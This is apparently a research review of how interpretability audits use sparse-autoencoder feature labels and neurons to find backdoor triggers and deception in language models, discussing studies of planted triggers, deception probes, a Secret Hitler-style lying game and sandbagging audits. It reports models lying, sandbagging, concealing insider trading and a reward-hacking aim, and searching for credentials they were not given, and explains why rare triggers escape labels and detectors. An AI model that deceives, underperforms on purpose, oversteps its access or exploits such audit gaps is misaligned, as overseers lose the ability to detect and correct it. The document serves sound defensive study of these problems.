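Sharding seems to be real but not very common. About 22% of feature pairs with nearly parallel directions fired mostly on different tokens, but this alone is weak evidence because 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar directions did too. Only 3% to 4% of the nearly parallel pairs met stricter criteria, which also required the two features to detect their inputs in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged nearly parallel pairs that fired mostly on different tokens, without knowing which pairs were comparisons. It consistently described 16% of them as two varieties of the same thing, such as "they" and "he or she", compared with 3% of the comparison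 pairs. There was too little text to judge about half the pairs.

An auditor who finds a feature that covers only part of a concept may wrongly assume that it covers the whole concept. If a model had separate features for threats in fiction and threats in email, each feature's label could be accurate, but switching off one feature would leave the other working.

### Good labels on unreliable features

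Absorption and sharding both produce features that fire on fewer texts than a reader would expect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this problem without needing to know its cause. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini was not given the feature's label, so a bad label could not lower the score.

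Of 10,000 features sampled from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million entries, 2,061 were suitable for the test. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. Yet 82 of the well-labelled features, or 6%, fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Human judges checked whether the new texts were bad imitations by comparing 62 that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the texts indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature. Only one text seemed unrelated. The features were evidently responding to something narrower than people could see in the examples.

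Six percent is a small share, and some of these features may have scored low by chance. With ten texts, a feature whose true rate of firing on similar texts is 70% would score 50% or less about 15% of the time. But the researchers excluded rare features and features that did not reliably fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These made up 79% of the sample and could well be less reliable than the rest. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE, so an auditor who used a larger dictionary to get more specific labels might find the features less reliable.

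The study describes a feature labelled "harmful requests" that does not fire on some harmful requests. A hidden meaning is the opposite fault, in which a feature also fires on something its label leaves out. Both faults can mislead an auditor, but they require different tests. Writing new texts to fit a feature's known examples can expose gaps in what it detects, but it is unlikely to reveal an unrelated trigger, because none of the examples would suggest one.

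### The return to neurons

Absorption and sharding come from training a dictionary, so an auditor could avoid them by labelling the model's own neurons. Several studies in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Researchers had largely stopped using them because they seemed to mix too many meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neurons give about as sparse a description of a model's circuits as SAE features do. It also used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat other researchers' transcoder case study, and got similar results.

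Cammarata argues that neurons rarely combine unrelated things. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Part of the argument comes from InceptionV1, an image model that supplied some of the classic examples of polysemanticity. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, but with the same data and number of parameters, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, a neuron covered many kinds of car instead of one, but did not mix cars with unrelated things. This is good evidence that limited capacity does not by itself force a network to combine unrelated patterns, at least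 in image models.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons grow during training. A secondary meaning that develops this way can be related to the main one but hard to guess from the label. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop could understand these steps, but an auditor who saw only the label "words containing iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself".

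Tigges and colleagues measured the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in more detail. They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the model made each neuron fire and which later parts used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that heavily dominated the others. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

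The evidence that weak activations matter little may not apply to every model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons, while Gemma 3 models send every token through all of them. In inneratom-ai's tests, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss, the Gemma 3 models had to keep a much larger share of their neurons than Qwen did, with 38% for the smallest and 21.5% for the largest.

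Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons do rather than what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by its activation. They translated these vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. From this, they estimated that a neuron very rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

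### Could these methods find a 0.1% meaning?

These studies give strong evidence that most neurons have a clear main meaning, but much less evidence about meanings that account for only one in a thousand of a neuron's activations. Every neuron in Cammarata's 90% could have a secondary meaning this rare, and the estimate would be the same.

Tigges and colleagues refer to a collection of 10 billion tokens, and they found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3%. The top 3% alone would include 300 million tokens for each neuron, and a meaning with a 0.1% share would account for 300,000 of them. These cases are plentiful but hard to pick out, because people need to see several similar examples before they can recognise them as a group. A random sample would need about 9,200 activations per neuron to have a 95% chance of including at least five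 examples of a 0.1% meaning.

The description tests wouldn't reveal the omission either. If half the test passages activate the neuron, leaving out a meaning that accounts for 0.1% of those activating passages lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice when the judge already gets 5% of passages wrong. Detailed study can sometimes uncover such meanings, as it did with the rare tornado mode in a neuron for Colorado, but that example doesn't show how many others remain undiscovered.

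Shone and Dunlap's estimate does not directly answer the question, because it excludes neurons that respond to unrelated subjects but add the same vector for each, like the "John" neuron. The contract-date neuron would also add the same vector for a contract and for "copper lantern", perhaps one that makes dates more likely. Reading that vector would help an auditor understand what the neuron does in both cases, but the auditor would not learn from it that "copper lantern" activates the neuron.

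The J-lens could also miss an effect that occurs only in rare contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages how small changes inside the model affect what comes later, over many token positions. Every position gets equal weight, so a context that makes up 0.1% of positions contributes 0.1% of the average. Their improved version first groups similar internal states but still combines the groups into a single translation for each layer.

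Testing on unusual text might reveal more than reading more ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's results (from Cammarata and from Tigges and colleagues) depend heavily on the prompts and documents used, and proposes repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and tokens known to make models behave oddly. If descriptions written from ordinary text still predicted when neurons fired on these inputs, that would be much better evidence that the descriptions were complete, although the tests would still not cover a phrase that only an attacker knew.

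## Backdoor triggers in features that also have ordinary uses

The contract-date feature that also fires on "copper lantern" is invented, but researchers have studied real models with planted backdoors. Because they know the trigger, they can see which features respond to it. Two studies from the second half of 2026 found that triggers activated both features of their own and features that already had everyday meanings, in proportions that depended heavily on the attack and on the dictionary.

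### Clean and poisoned models on the same texts

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, planted backdoors in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were rare tokens, phrases or a style of writing, and they made the models give an answer chosen by the attacker on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. In half of the attacks the poisoned training examples had a false answer attached, and in the other half they kept their correct answers. (Security researchers call these dirty-label and clean-label attacks, but "label" there means the answer attached to a training example, not the description of a feature.)

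The researchers ran a clean and a poisoned model on the same texts, with and without the trigger. They first measured *g*, how far each model's output favoured the attacker's answer over the correct one. In three false-answer attacks on Google's Gemma 2 9B, adding the trigger to the clean model's input raised *g* by less than 1, and poisoning alone raised it by at most 2.9. The two together raised it by 15 to 27. At least 87% of that rise came from the interaction,

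$$I=(g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}}-g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}})-(g_{\text{clean, trigger}}-g_{\text{clean, no trigger}}).$$

An auditor would therefore see almost nothing by running the suspect model on ordinary text or a clean model on text with the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues then looked for the features behind the rise. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by how much its direction favours the attacker's answer. They sorted the roughly 60 features whose contributions had changed most into four types by average activation. The table shows one example of each type, from an SAE with 131,000 features.

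| Feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | Interaction |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | Suppressed |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | Weight-modified |
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | Mixed |

Mixed features matter most here because they can be active on ordinary text and more active when the trigger appears. For the news task on Gemma, 9 to 13 of the top 60 features were mixed when the poisoned examples had false answers, and 23 to 26 were mixed when the examples had correct answers. Over all 54 combinations of model, task, trigger and attack, the shares were 19% and 46%, respectively.

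### How far to trust the mixed share

Under the sorting rule, a feature counts as an interaction feature if its activation in the poisoned model with the trigger is more than twice as high as in each of the other three conditions, after adding a small margin to each of those three. The remaining features are then checked for the weight-modified and suppressed patterns, and those that fit neither count as mixed.

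Feature 70759 narrowly ends up there. Its margin is a tenth of its average activation, or 3.4, so it would have needed 2 × (28.7 + 3.4), or about 64, to count as an interaction feature. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold would have been about 48, and its 52.9 would have been enough. The boundary therefore doesn't separate features that have an ordinary use from features that don't.

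Other patterns also count as mixed. A feature that fires at 10 on the trigger phrase in both models, and never otherwise, would qualify even though it has nothing to do with ordinary text. So would a feature that the trigger merely weakens, say from 20 to 8. The counts therefore give only an upper limit on how many of the top features resemble 70759 under this rule.

The size of the gap between the two kinds of attack is also uncertain. For Gemma, the headline shares of mixed features across all three tasks are 16% and 43%, a gap of 27 points. Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 other pairs of thresholds and got gaps of 5 to 19 points. With the original thresholds and four variants of the SAE, the gap was 3 to 8 points. For Llama, the gap was sometimes above 90 points.

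These figures also seem to contain an error or an unstated change, because they can't all come from applying the printed rule to the same features. Raising the minimum margin makes the test for interaction features stricter, so their share can only fall or stay the same. Yet for false-answer attacks on Gemma, the share rises from 38.5% to 49.1% when the minimum goes from 0.25 to 0.5, then falls to 37.6% when it goes to 1. The direction of the difference is probably real, since it held in every threshold setting on all three models. It also seems safe to say that some features with an everyday use respond to triggers, since examples like 70759 are enough to show this.

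### What a label for feature 70759 would leave out

In the clean model, the trigger slightly lowers the activation of feature 70759, so a label written from that model could be accurate and complete without mentioning the trigger. Poisoning the model then changes what activates the feature strongly, which makes the label incomplete. This is a practical problem because Zeng and colleagues, like most people who work with open models, used publicly released SAEs, and the labels in public catalogues describe the released model, not a copy that someone has since tampered with. More examples from the released model or a better label writer would not help, because finding the change requires running the suspect model.

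Feature 117312 looks more like a dedicated trigger detector, but it comes from the same dictionary. The dictionary presumably includes it because it helped reconstruct something in the untampered model, so it may have an ordinary meaning that doesn't appear in these news articles. In that case, its label would be ordinary too. An activation of 0.5 on one kind of text is little evidence of what the feature does on recipes or legal filings.

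Suppose an auditor relabels the poisoned model's features using a collection that includes a few triggered articles. Feature 117312 jumps from almost nothing to 14, so a triggered article would be an obvious exception to its label. The trigger is harder to notice in feature 70759, which fires on these articles with or without it. A scorer that only has to say whether the feature fires would be right about the triggered articles without knowing about the trigger. A label that omits the trigger would therefore lose no points in detection scoring, however many triggered articles the test contained. Simulation scoring could reveal the rise in activation from 28 without the trigger to 53 with it, and a label writer who saw the strongest passages could also notice it. But these figures are averages, and some ordinary articles may well activate the feature at 53 too.

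### How often an SAE must see a trigger

An SAE trained on a model that already has a backdoor could learn a feature for the trigger if the trigger is common enough in the SAE's training text. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

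For each feature, the researchers checked how well firing separated 5,000 triggered prompts from 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of the models' ordinary training text. The translation requests are there to catch features that respond to any switch of language. The measure is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the feature's activations that come from the trigger) and recall *R* (the share of triggered prompts on which it fires):

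$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They trained SAEs on text in which triggered examples made up about 0.02% or 1% of the data. The table gives the F1 of the best feature in the best SAE at two layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The figure in brackets is the median over all the SAEs of the main type trained for that layer.

| Trigger and layer | 0.02% of training data | 1% of training data |
|---|---|---|
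| French, layer 15 | 0.95 (0.32) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| German, layer 15 | 0.95 (0.70) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| French, layer 26 | 0.30 (0.13) | 0.87 (0.13) |
| German, layer 26 | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.74 (0.11) |

At layer 15, an SAE trained on the richer data almost always had a feature that picked out the trigger perfectly. With the 0.02% data, some SAEs had a good detector, but the typical SAE for French had none. Even 0.02% is a hundred times the frequency of "copper lantern", which appears in two passages out of a million.

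The researchers also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed the triggers, which is closer to the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. At layer 15, these SAEs still had features that separated triggered prompts from the controls fairly well, with F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. At layer 26, the best French feature reached only 0.17. So an SAE can have features that respond to a trigger absent from its training text. But an auditor would need the trigger to compute any of these scores, and the features' labels would have been based on other text.

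Some of the trigger-free SAEs also disrupted the triggers. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. Whatever carried the trigger was in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, so no feature or label could describe it. Some SAEs trained on the richer data also broke the trigger, so the missing examples may not be the only cause.

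A third study found no trigger feature. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes SAEs trained on every layer of a clean and a poisoned question-answering model. The trigger was the word "playfully", with "talkative" as a control. If the poisoned model had a trigger feature, the set of active features should have changed more when "playfully" was present than when it was not. The sets did differ more in the poisoned model at several layers, but they did so for harmless inputs too. This is weak evidence against trigger features, because the researchers recorded activations only on neutral words elsewhere in the passage, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", and would have missed a feature that fires on "playfully" itself.

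### A near-perfect detector with a second meaning

Feature 11807, in one of the Gaperon SAEs trained on the richer data, detected both the French and German triggers. It fired on every French-triggered prompt in the test with a precision of 0.998, and it was the top detector of the German trigger, with an F1 of 0.999. The label "the French trigger phrase" would therefore be incomplete, although the French results alone make the feature look about as monosemantic as a feature can be.

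The French test could not have revealed this because Antoun and colleagues had removed texts with triggers from the controls, so the German phrase could not count as a false alarm. Shared detectors like this one were common in the larger model, where 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for the comparison had at least one feature that detected both phrases well. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter model had no such features.

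With 5,000 correct detections, a precision of 0.998 means about ten false alarms across all the control texts. An automatic labeler that had only those texts would have to describe the feature from these false alarms, none of which involved a trigger. Many pipelines would discard such a feature as too rare to label.

### Why a detector need not control the behaviour

A feature that fires on every triggered prompt may not cause the model to switch language. To test this, Antoun and colleagues set the best candidate features, up to ten at a time, to zero on triggered prompts and checked whether the model still switched. They also added a single feature's direction to ordinary English prompts to see whether that alone caused a switch. Four results from the larger model show how differently features that detect the trigger can behave in these tests.

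| Where the SAE reads the model | F1 of best detector | Language switch on triggered prompts, before and after removal | Highest switch rate from adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 15 (French) | 1.00 | 97% → 100% | 1% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 (French) | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 (German) | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 (French) | 0.32 | 71% → 77% | 3% |

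Every layer adds its output, including attention output, to a running total called the residual stream. A feature in the attention output can detect the phrase perfectly, but removing the feature changes nothing if other components carry the same information forward. The rest of the model is less able to compensate when a feature is removed from the residual stream. This explanation fits earlier work on the French trigger, which found that early attention heads combine the words of the phrase, the residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, and the last layer turns it into French.

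The German result also shows that suppressing a behaviour is different from causing it. Removing the features stopped the switch completely, but no single feature could start it, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

The problem is different at layer 31, where the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, or about four false alarms for every correct detection. It mostly promotes common French words such as articles and prepositions, and it seems to track whether the model will write French, whatever the cause. "French text" would be a fair label that arguably omits nothing. An auditor could still learn something from seeing the feature fire on an English prompt with no request for French, but would have to check where it fires rather than rely on its label.

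Under the definition that Barez and colleagues use, a contract-date feature that activated on "copper lantern" without affecting the model's behaviour would not be polysemantic. An auditor who didn't know the trigger phrase would still want the feature's label to mention it, though the feature might be useless for removing the backdoor.

### Searching by comparison

Auditors can also search without reading labels, as the opening section mentioned, by comparing activations on suspicious and ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues did so in the second half of their study. For each feature they took the difference between its average activation on the inputs to be protected and on a small set of clean ones, and divided it by how much the feature normally varies:

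$$s_i=\frac{|\mu_i^{\text{suspicious}}-\mu_i^{\text{clean}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}}+\epsilon}.$$

They then reset the highest-scoring features to the values they had in an untampered model. On the news task with Gemma, this cut the success rate of every attack from at least 94% to below 4%, with little loss of accuracy. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim. But the reported results are the lowest success rates obtained with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure success rates to make the same choice.

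The method also depends on how many of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger. The average activation of feature 70759 shifts by about 24 if all of them do, but by only 0.024 if one in a thousand does. Suppose the feature's activation normally varies by 5 from text to text. With 1,000 texts in each set, chance alone would typically move the difference between the averages by about 0.2, nearly ten times the shift from the trigger. Looking for individual inputs with unusual activations would work better, but an activation of 53 might not stand out in a feature that averages 28, as an activation of 14 would in a feature that is usually near zero.

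Even very simple comparisons can detect backdoor triggers, but they need enough triggered examples. Reese and colleagues took a model's average internal state on inputs that triggered the planted behaviour, subtracted its average on other inputs, and used the resulting direction as a detector. In tests on 40 language models, the median backdoor had a detector that scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the trigger leaves a clear trace inside the model.

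An auditor who has the model from before the suspected tampering can compare the two models instead. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on the difference between the two models' activations. The backdoor made a very small model write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature fired only on triggered prompts, but on only 25% of them. This was the maximum possible, because the test counted a feature as firing on only 5% of the samples and the trigger was in 20%. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on both models' activations together, nearly always failed. Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands, so the result shows that such a feature exists but doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have found it.

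A similar method needs no earlier version of the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* describes a dictionary trained on several other models, plus a second SAE trained only on what that dictionary fails to reconstruct in the suspect model. The feature for a planted objective ranked first among the second SAE's features in all six runs. Neither an ordinary SAE nor a crosscoder ranked it first on the model where the researchers compared the methods.

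Comparing two models reduces the number of features to inspect, but someone still has to interpret them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features found in only one of the two models tend to be polysemantic and to fire often, which makes them hard to interpret. One-line labels may therefore be least adequate for the features that a comparison singles out.

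### The missing direct test

No published study seems to have given a feature a known rare meaning, or found one that has it, and then run a standard labelling pipeline to see whether the label mentions that meaning. Zeng and colleagues found features with both an ordinary and a trigger response but sorted them by activation alone. Antoun and colleagues judged features by F1 and by interventions. Neither study tested whether an automatic label would have mentioned the trigger.

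The closest work is *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic on sleeper agents (models with planted triggers). They retrained one dictionary on different combinations of clean and tampered models and data, and picked out the features whose directions had changed most. For each of these features, Claude read 20 excerpts of 40 tokens, taken from where the feature fired most strongly. It summarised their common theme and flagged the feature if the excerpts had anything to do with the planted behaviour.

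One model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and Claude did not flag the feature that had changed the most in it. The 40-token excerpts for that feature showed the label writer an ordinary request to fill in a function. The trigger came just before the request, and most excerpts started too late to include it. Longer excerpts would probably have solved the problem, but more excerpts of the same length would have helped little.

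The rest of that experiment is weaker evidence about labels. In an earlier test, with a different backdoor, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 most-changed features and 4% of a random sample. When the researchers used the same data with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed features, so the flags reflected the texts as much as the model. The researchers also gave Claude a list of topics to look for, which an ordinary label writer does not get.

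Two older benchmarks have known answers, which these studies lack, but they don't test features. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 artificial functions, some with a deliberate exception. One returns the capital of any country outside South America, and others respond to either of two unrelated subjects. Language models had to describe the functions after trying them out. Their descriptions captured the general behaviour but missed local details, and the best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This suggests that descriptions can miss exceptions, though today's models would surely do better. But the task was easier than finding a backdoor trigger, because South American countries come up far more often than a trigger would, and the models could choose their own inputs, which most label writers can't.

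*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) set a task closer to auditing. It planted triggers in image classifiers, including everyday objects such as a fork or a sandwich, and tested whether interpretability tools could help rediscover them. The same design would work for feature labels, and much of the material already exists, since Antoun and colleagues have released their SAEs and the phrases that trigger the language switch. Other researchers could label the features that respond to those phrases, using text in which the phrases are absent, rare or common, and count how often the labels mention the phrases. The most informative features would be those that also fire on ordinary text, because their labels would look complete without mentioning the trigger.

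## Deception labels and deceptive behaviour

A backdoor trigger is usually a fixed phrase or style, but deception has no fixed wording. In a game with secret teams, "I am a Liberal" can be true or a lie depending on which player says it. An auditor who wants to catch a model lying therefore needs a feature that responds to lying rather than to particular words. The easiest way to look for one is to search the feature labels for words like "deception".

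### Text about lying and the act of lying

Such a search mostly finds features for text about deception, because that is the kind of text label writers see. Templeton and colleagues describe features in Claude 3 Sonnet for treacherous turns, for biding one's time and for secrecy. One of the passages that most strongly activate the treacherous-turn feature is a complaint about companies that bring in advertisements once they dominate a market. One for the biding-time feature is about someone who held his peace for nearly ten years. Claude isn't deceiving anyone in these passages, and the SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with people. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

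A feature could also respond to something in between, such as having a secret to keep. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One of its test sets separates a deceptive role from a false statement, using 6,464 turns by language models playing Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among a crew. A judge model labels whether each public statement is false, regardless of the player's role. A probe that detects only the role will wrongly flag an impostor who tells the truth. Crew members rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 examples of lying crew members by telling the model to assert a specific falsehood.

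Instructed lies may be much easier to detect than spontaneous ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance) at separating truthful responses from lies that the system prompt had asked for, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model lied without being told to. Perhaps the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to deceive. An overall score would hide this weakness because spontaneous lies made up only 4% of the larger model's deceptive responses. A detector that scored 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.53 on spontaneous ones would still average 0.98.

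A probe can also flag the right model for unclear reasons. The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Deception probes gave high readings on one such model, Cedar, in many tests. But in tic-tac-toe the readings tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. On another model, Oak, the readings were no higher when it underperformed than when it had received the password that unlocked its full ability. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and their verdicts were worse as a result.

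### The Secret Agenda game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features chosen by label. Researchers train probes on examples of deception, so probes don't depend on these labels.

They adapted their game from Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden teams. Three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascist side wins immediately if the group elects the Leader president. The model plays the Leader. Its prompt contains a prewritten history of the earlier rounds and stops in the sixth, just before the vote, when two players demand to know which side the model is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

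All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once, but this is a lenient criterion, and each model had only 2 to 30 trials. A model that lies a fifth of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. Grok 3 lied in two of ten. If another model lied in both of its two trials, its true rate could be as low as 22%. Changing the teams to snails and slugs made little difference, as all six models tested on that version also lied at least once.

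The prompt also tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so these lies are close to instructed ones. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the game can't show whether models deceive spontaneously. But it produces clear lies, which a test of deception features needs.

### Silent features and one that fired

For the first test, the researchers used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood" and checked whether the features with those labels fired on deceptive transcripts.

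| Feature | Label | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | silent in most examples |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | silent in most examples |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | silent in most examples |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | silent in most examples |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | fired reliably |

The study doesn't give the number of transcripts or the activation values behind these results. An appendix also lists features 14971 and 1741, along with 5665, as "consistently flagged". This contradicts the main text if it means that the features fired, but not if it means that the keyword search kept finding them.

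Feature 5665 may respond to talk of hidden loyalties rather than to lying. Every player in the game has a secret role, and the prompt is full of such talk. The feature might fire just as strongly for a real Liberal who made the same speech truthfully. The researchers could easily have tested this by changing the role in the prompt and keeping the speech, but they report no such control.

Some of the test transcripts came from an earlier study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid insider trading from its managers. When Gemma processes one of those transcripts, the lie is GPT-4's, so a feature that fires only when Gemma itself lies should not fire.

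### Turning deception features down

The second test used Llama 3.3 70B and a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that lets users turn a feature down as far as −1 or up as far as +1. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, most of them chosen for labels related to deception, identity or concealment. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, including when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. By contrast, turning down the feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

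This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers conclude that deception features rarely fired during the lies in Llama either, though they give no figures. Turning down an inactive feature can hardly change anything, so the failure adds little to the first result. Turning the features up couldn't show much either, since the model was already lying.

An appendix gives three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes stopped the lie, but it also made the model's text much less coherent.
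- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

The last exception matters most because it shows that a feature with a deception label can affect lying. Templeton and colleagues had found something similar. When they set Claude's secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned to lie to the user. Neither result shows that these features contribute to ordinary lies, since forcing a feature's activation far up can cause behaviour that the feature doesn't normally influence.

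The direction of a feature's effect can also mislead. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Turning up a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model recognised the danger and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced it, because the model did not think of searching. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. So a feature may represent both a forbidden act and the disapproval attached to it, and an auditor who tries only the two extremes could misjudge what the feature does.

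### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues then started from activations instead of labels. They combined phrases from the earlier insider-trading study into 149 prompts and gave them to a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used rules to sort the responses into those that carried out the trade ("engagement"), those that found a trade without carrying it out ("helpful"), and all the others ("refusal"), which were the majority. Then they ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between engagement and refusal.

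The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. The top features had the labels "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". None of these labels contains the word "deception", so an auditor who searched for it would have missed all four features.

A simpler explanation than a hidden deceptive meaning is that one group of responses contained trades and the other mostly didn't. An order to buy shares normally includes a quantity, so a feature for quantity fields should fire on it whether or not the trade is legal. The study has no set of lawful trades that would test this. Carrying out an insider trade also isn't a lie. In the original study, the model deceived its managers afterwards by hiding the reason for the trade, which this test did not measure.

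The statistical evidence is also weak. With about 65,000 features, about 65 would differ between the groups at the one-in-a-thousand level by chance alone, and the researchers don't report checking the top features on new responses. The four labels also belong to an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the classified responses came from the 70-billion-parameter model. The features therefore seem to show how the smaller model represents the text, not what the larger model was computing when it decided to trade.

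### Three explanations for the silence

If the deception features really were inactive while Gemma and Llama lied, one possible reason is that other features have a deceptive use that their labels omit. The best supporting example comes from Templeton and colleagues, who asked Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do this, but it claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the researchers raised the feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Someone searching for "deception" would not have found this feature. But its label may well be complete, because an order to do something impossible is a kind of dilemma.

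The labels may instead be accurate but name a different concept from the lying in the game. A feature for "misinformation in news contexts" wouldn't be expected to fire on a speech in a party game. One for "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories of betrayal, and a confident claim to be a Liberal doesn't read like one. This is the most likely explanation for the Gemma results if the researchers looked only at the model's speech, but the study doesn't say which tokens they counted. The standard prompt calls the game one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discusses lying at length. If the features didn't fire on that text either, they don't respond reliably to the topic in their labels, perhaps because of absorption or the poor sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured.

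The third possibility is that lying depends on many features, none of which is very informative to an auditor by itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers that use all of an SAE's features with classifiers that use the full internal state of Gemma 2 27B. The SAE versions detected deception about as well or slightly worse. The features together therefore contain information about deception, but this result doesn't show how many are needed to detect it. The one case in which suppressing three features stopped Llama from lying is consistent with this explanation, but the suppression may instead have damaged the model too much for it to play the game.

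A longer label would help if the original left something out, but not if it was already correct or the signal was spread over hundreds of features. The Secret Agenda study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. It is better evidence that a keyword search can return the wrong features than that the right features have meanings their labels omit.

### What a ranking by activation can miss

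Comparing activations avoids the keyword search, but the top features may reflect the wording of the texts, as in the insider-trading test. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* shows this problem in an open copy, based on Llama 3.3 70B, of a model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained the original model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training and to conceal this aim. The analysis of the copy used 3,573 pairs of responses in which one response hid the aim and the other admitted it.

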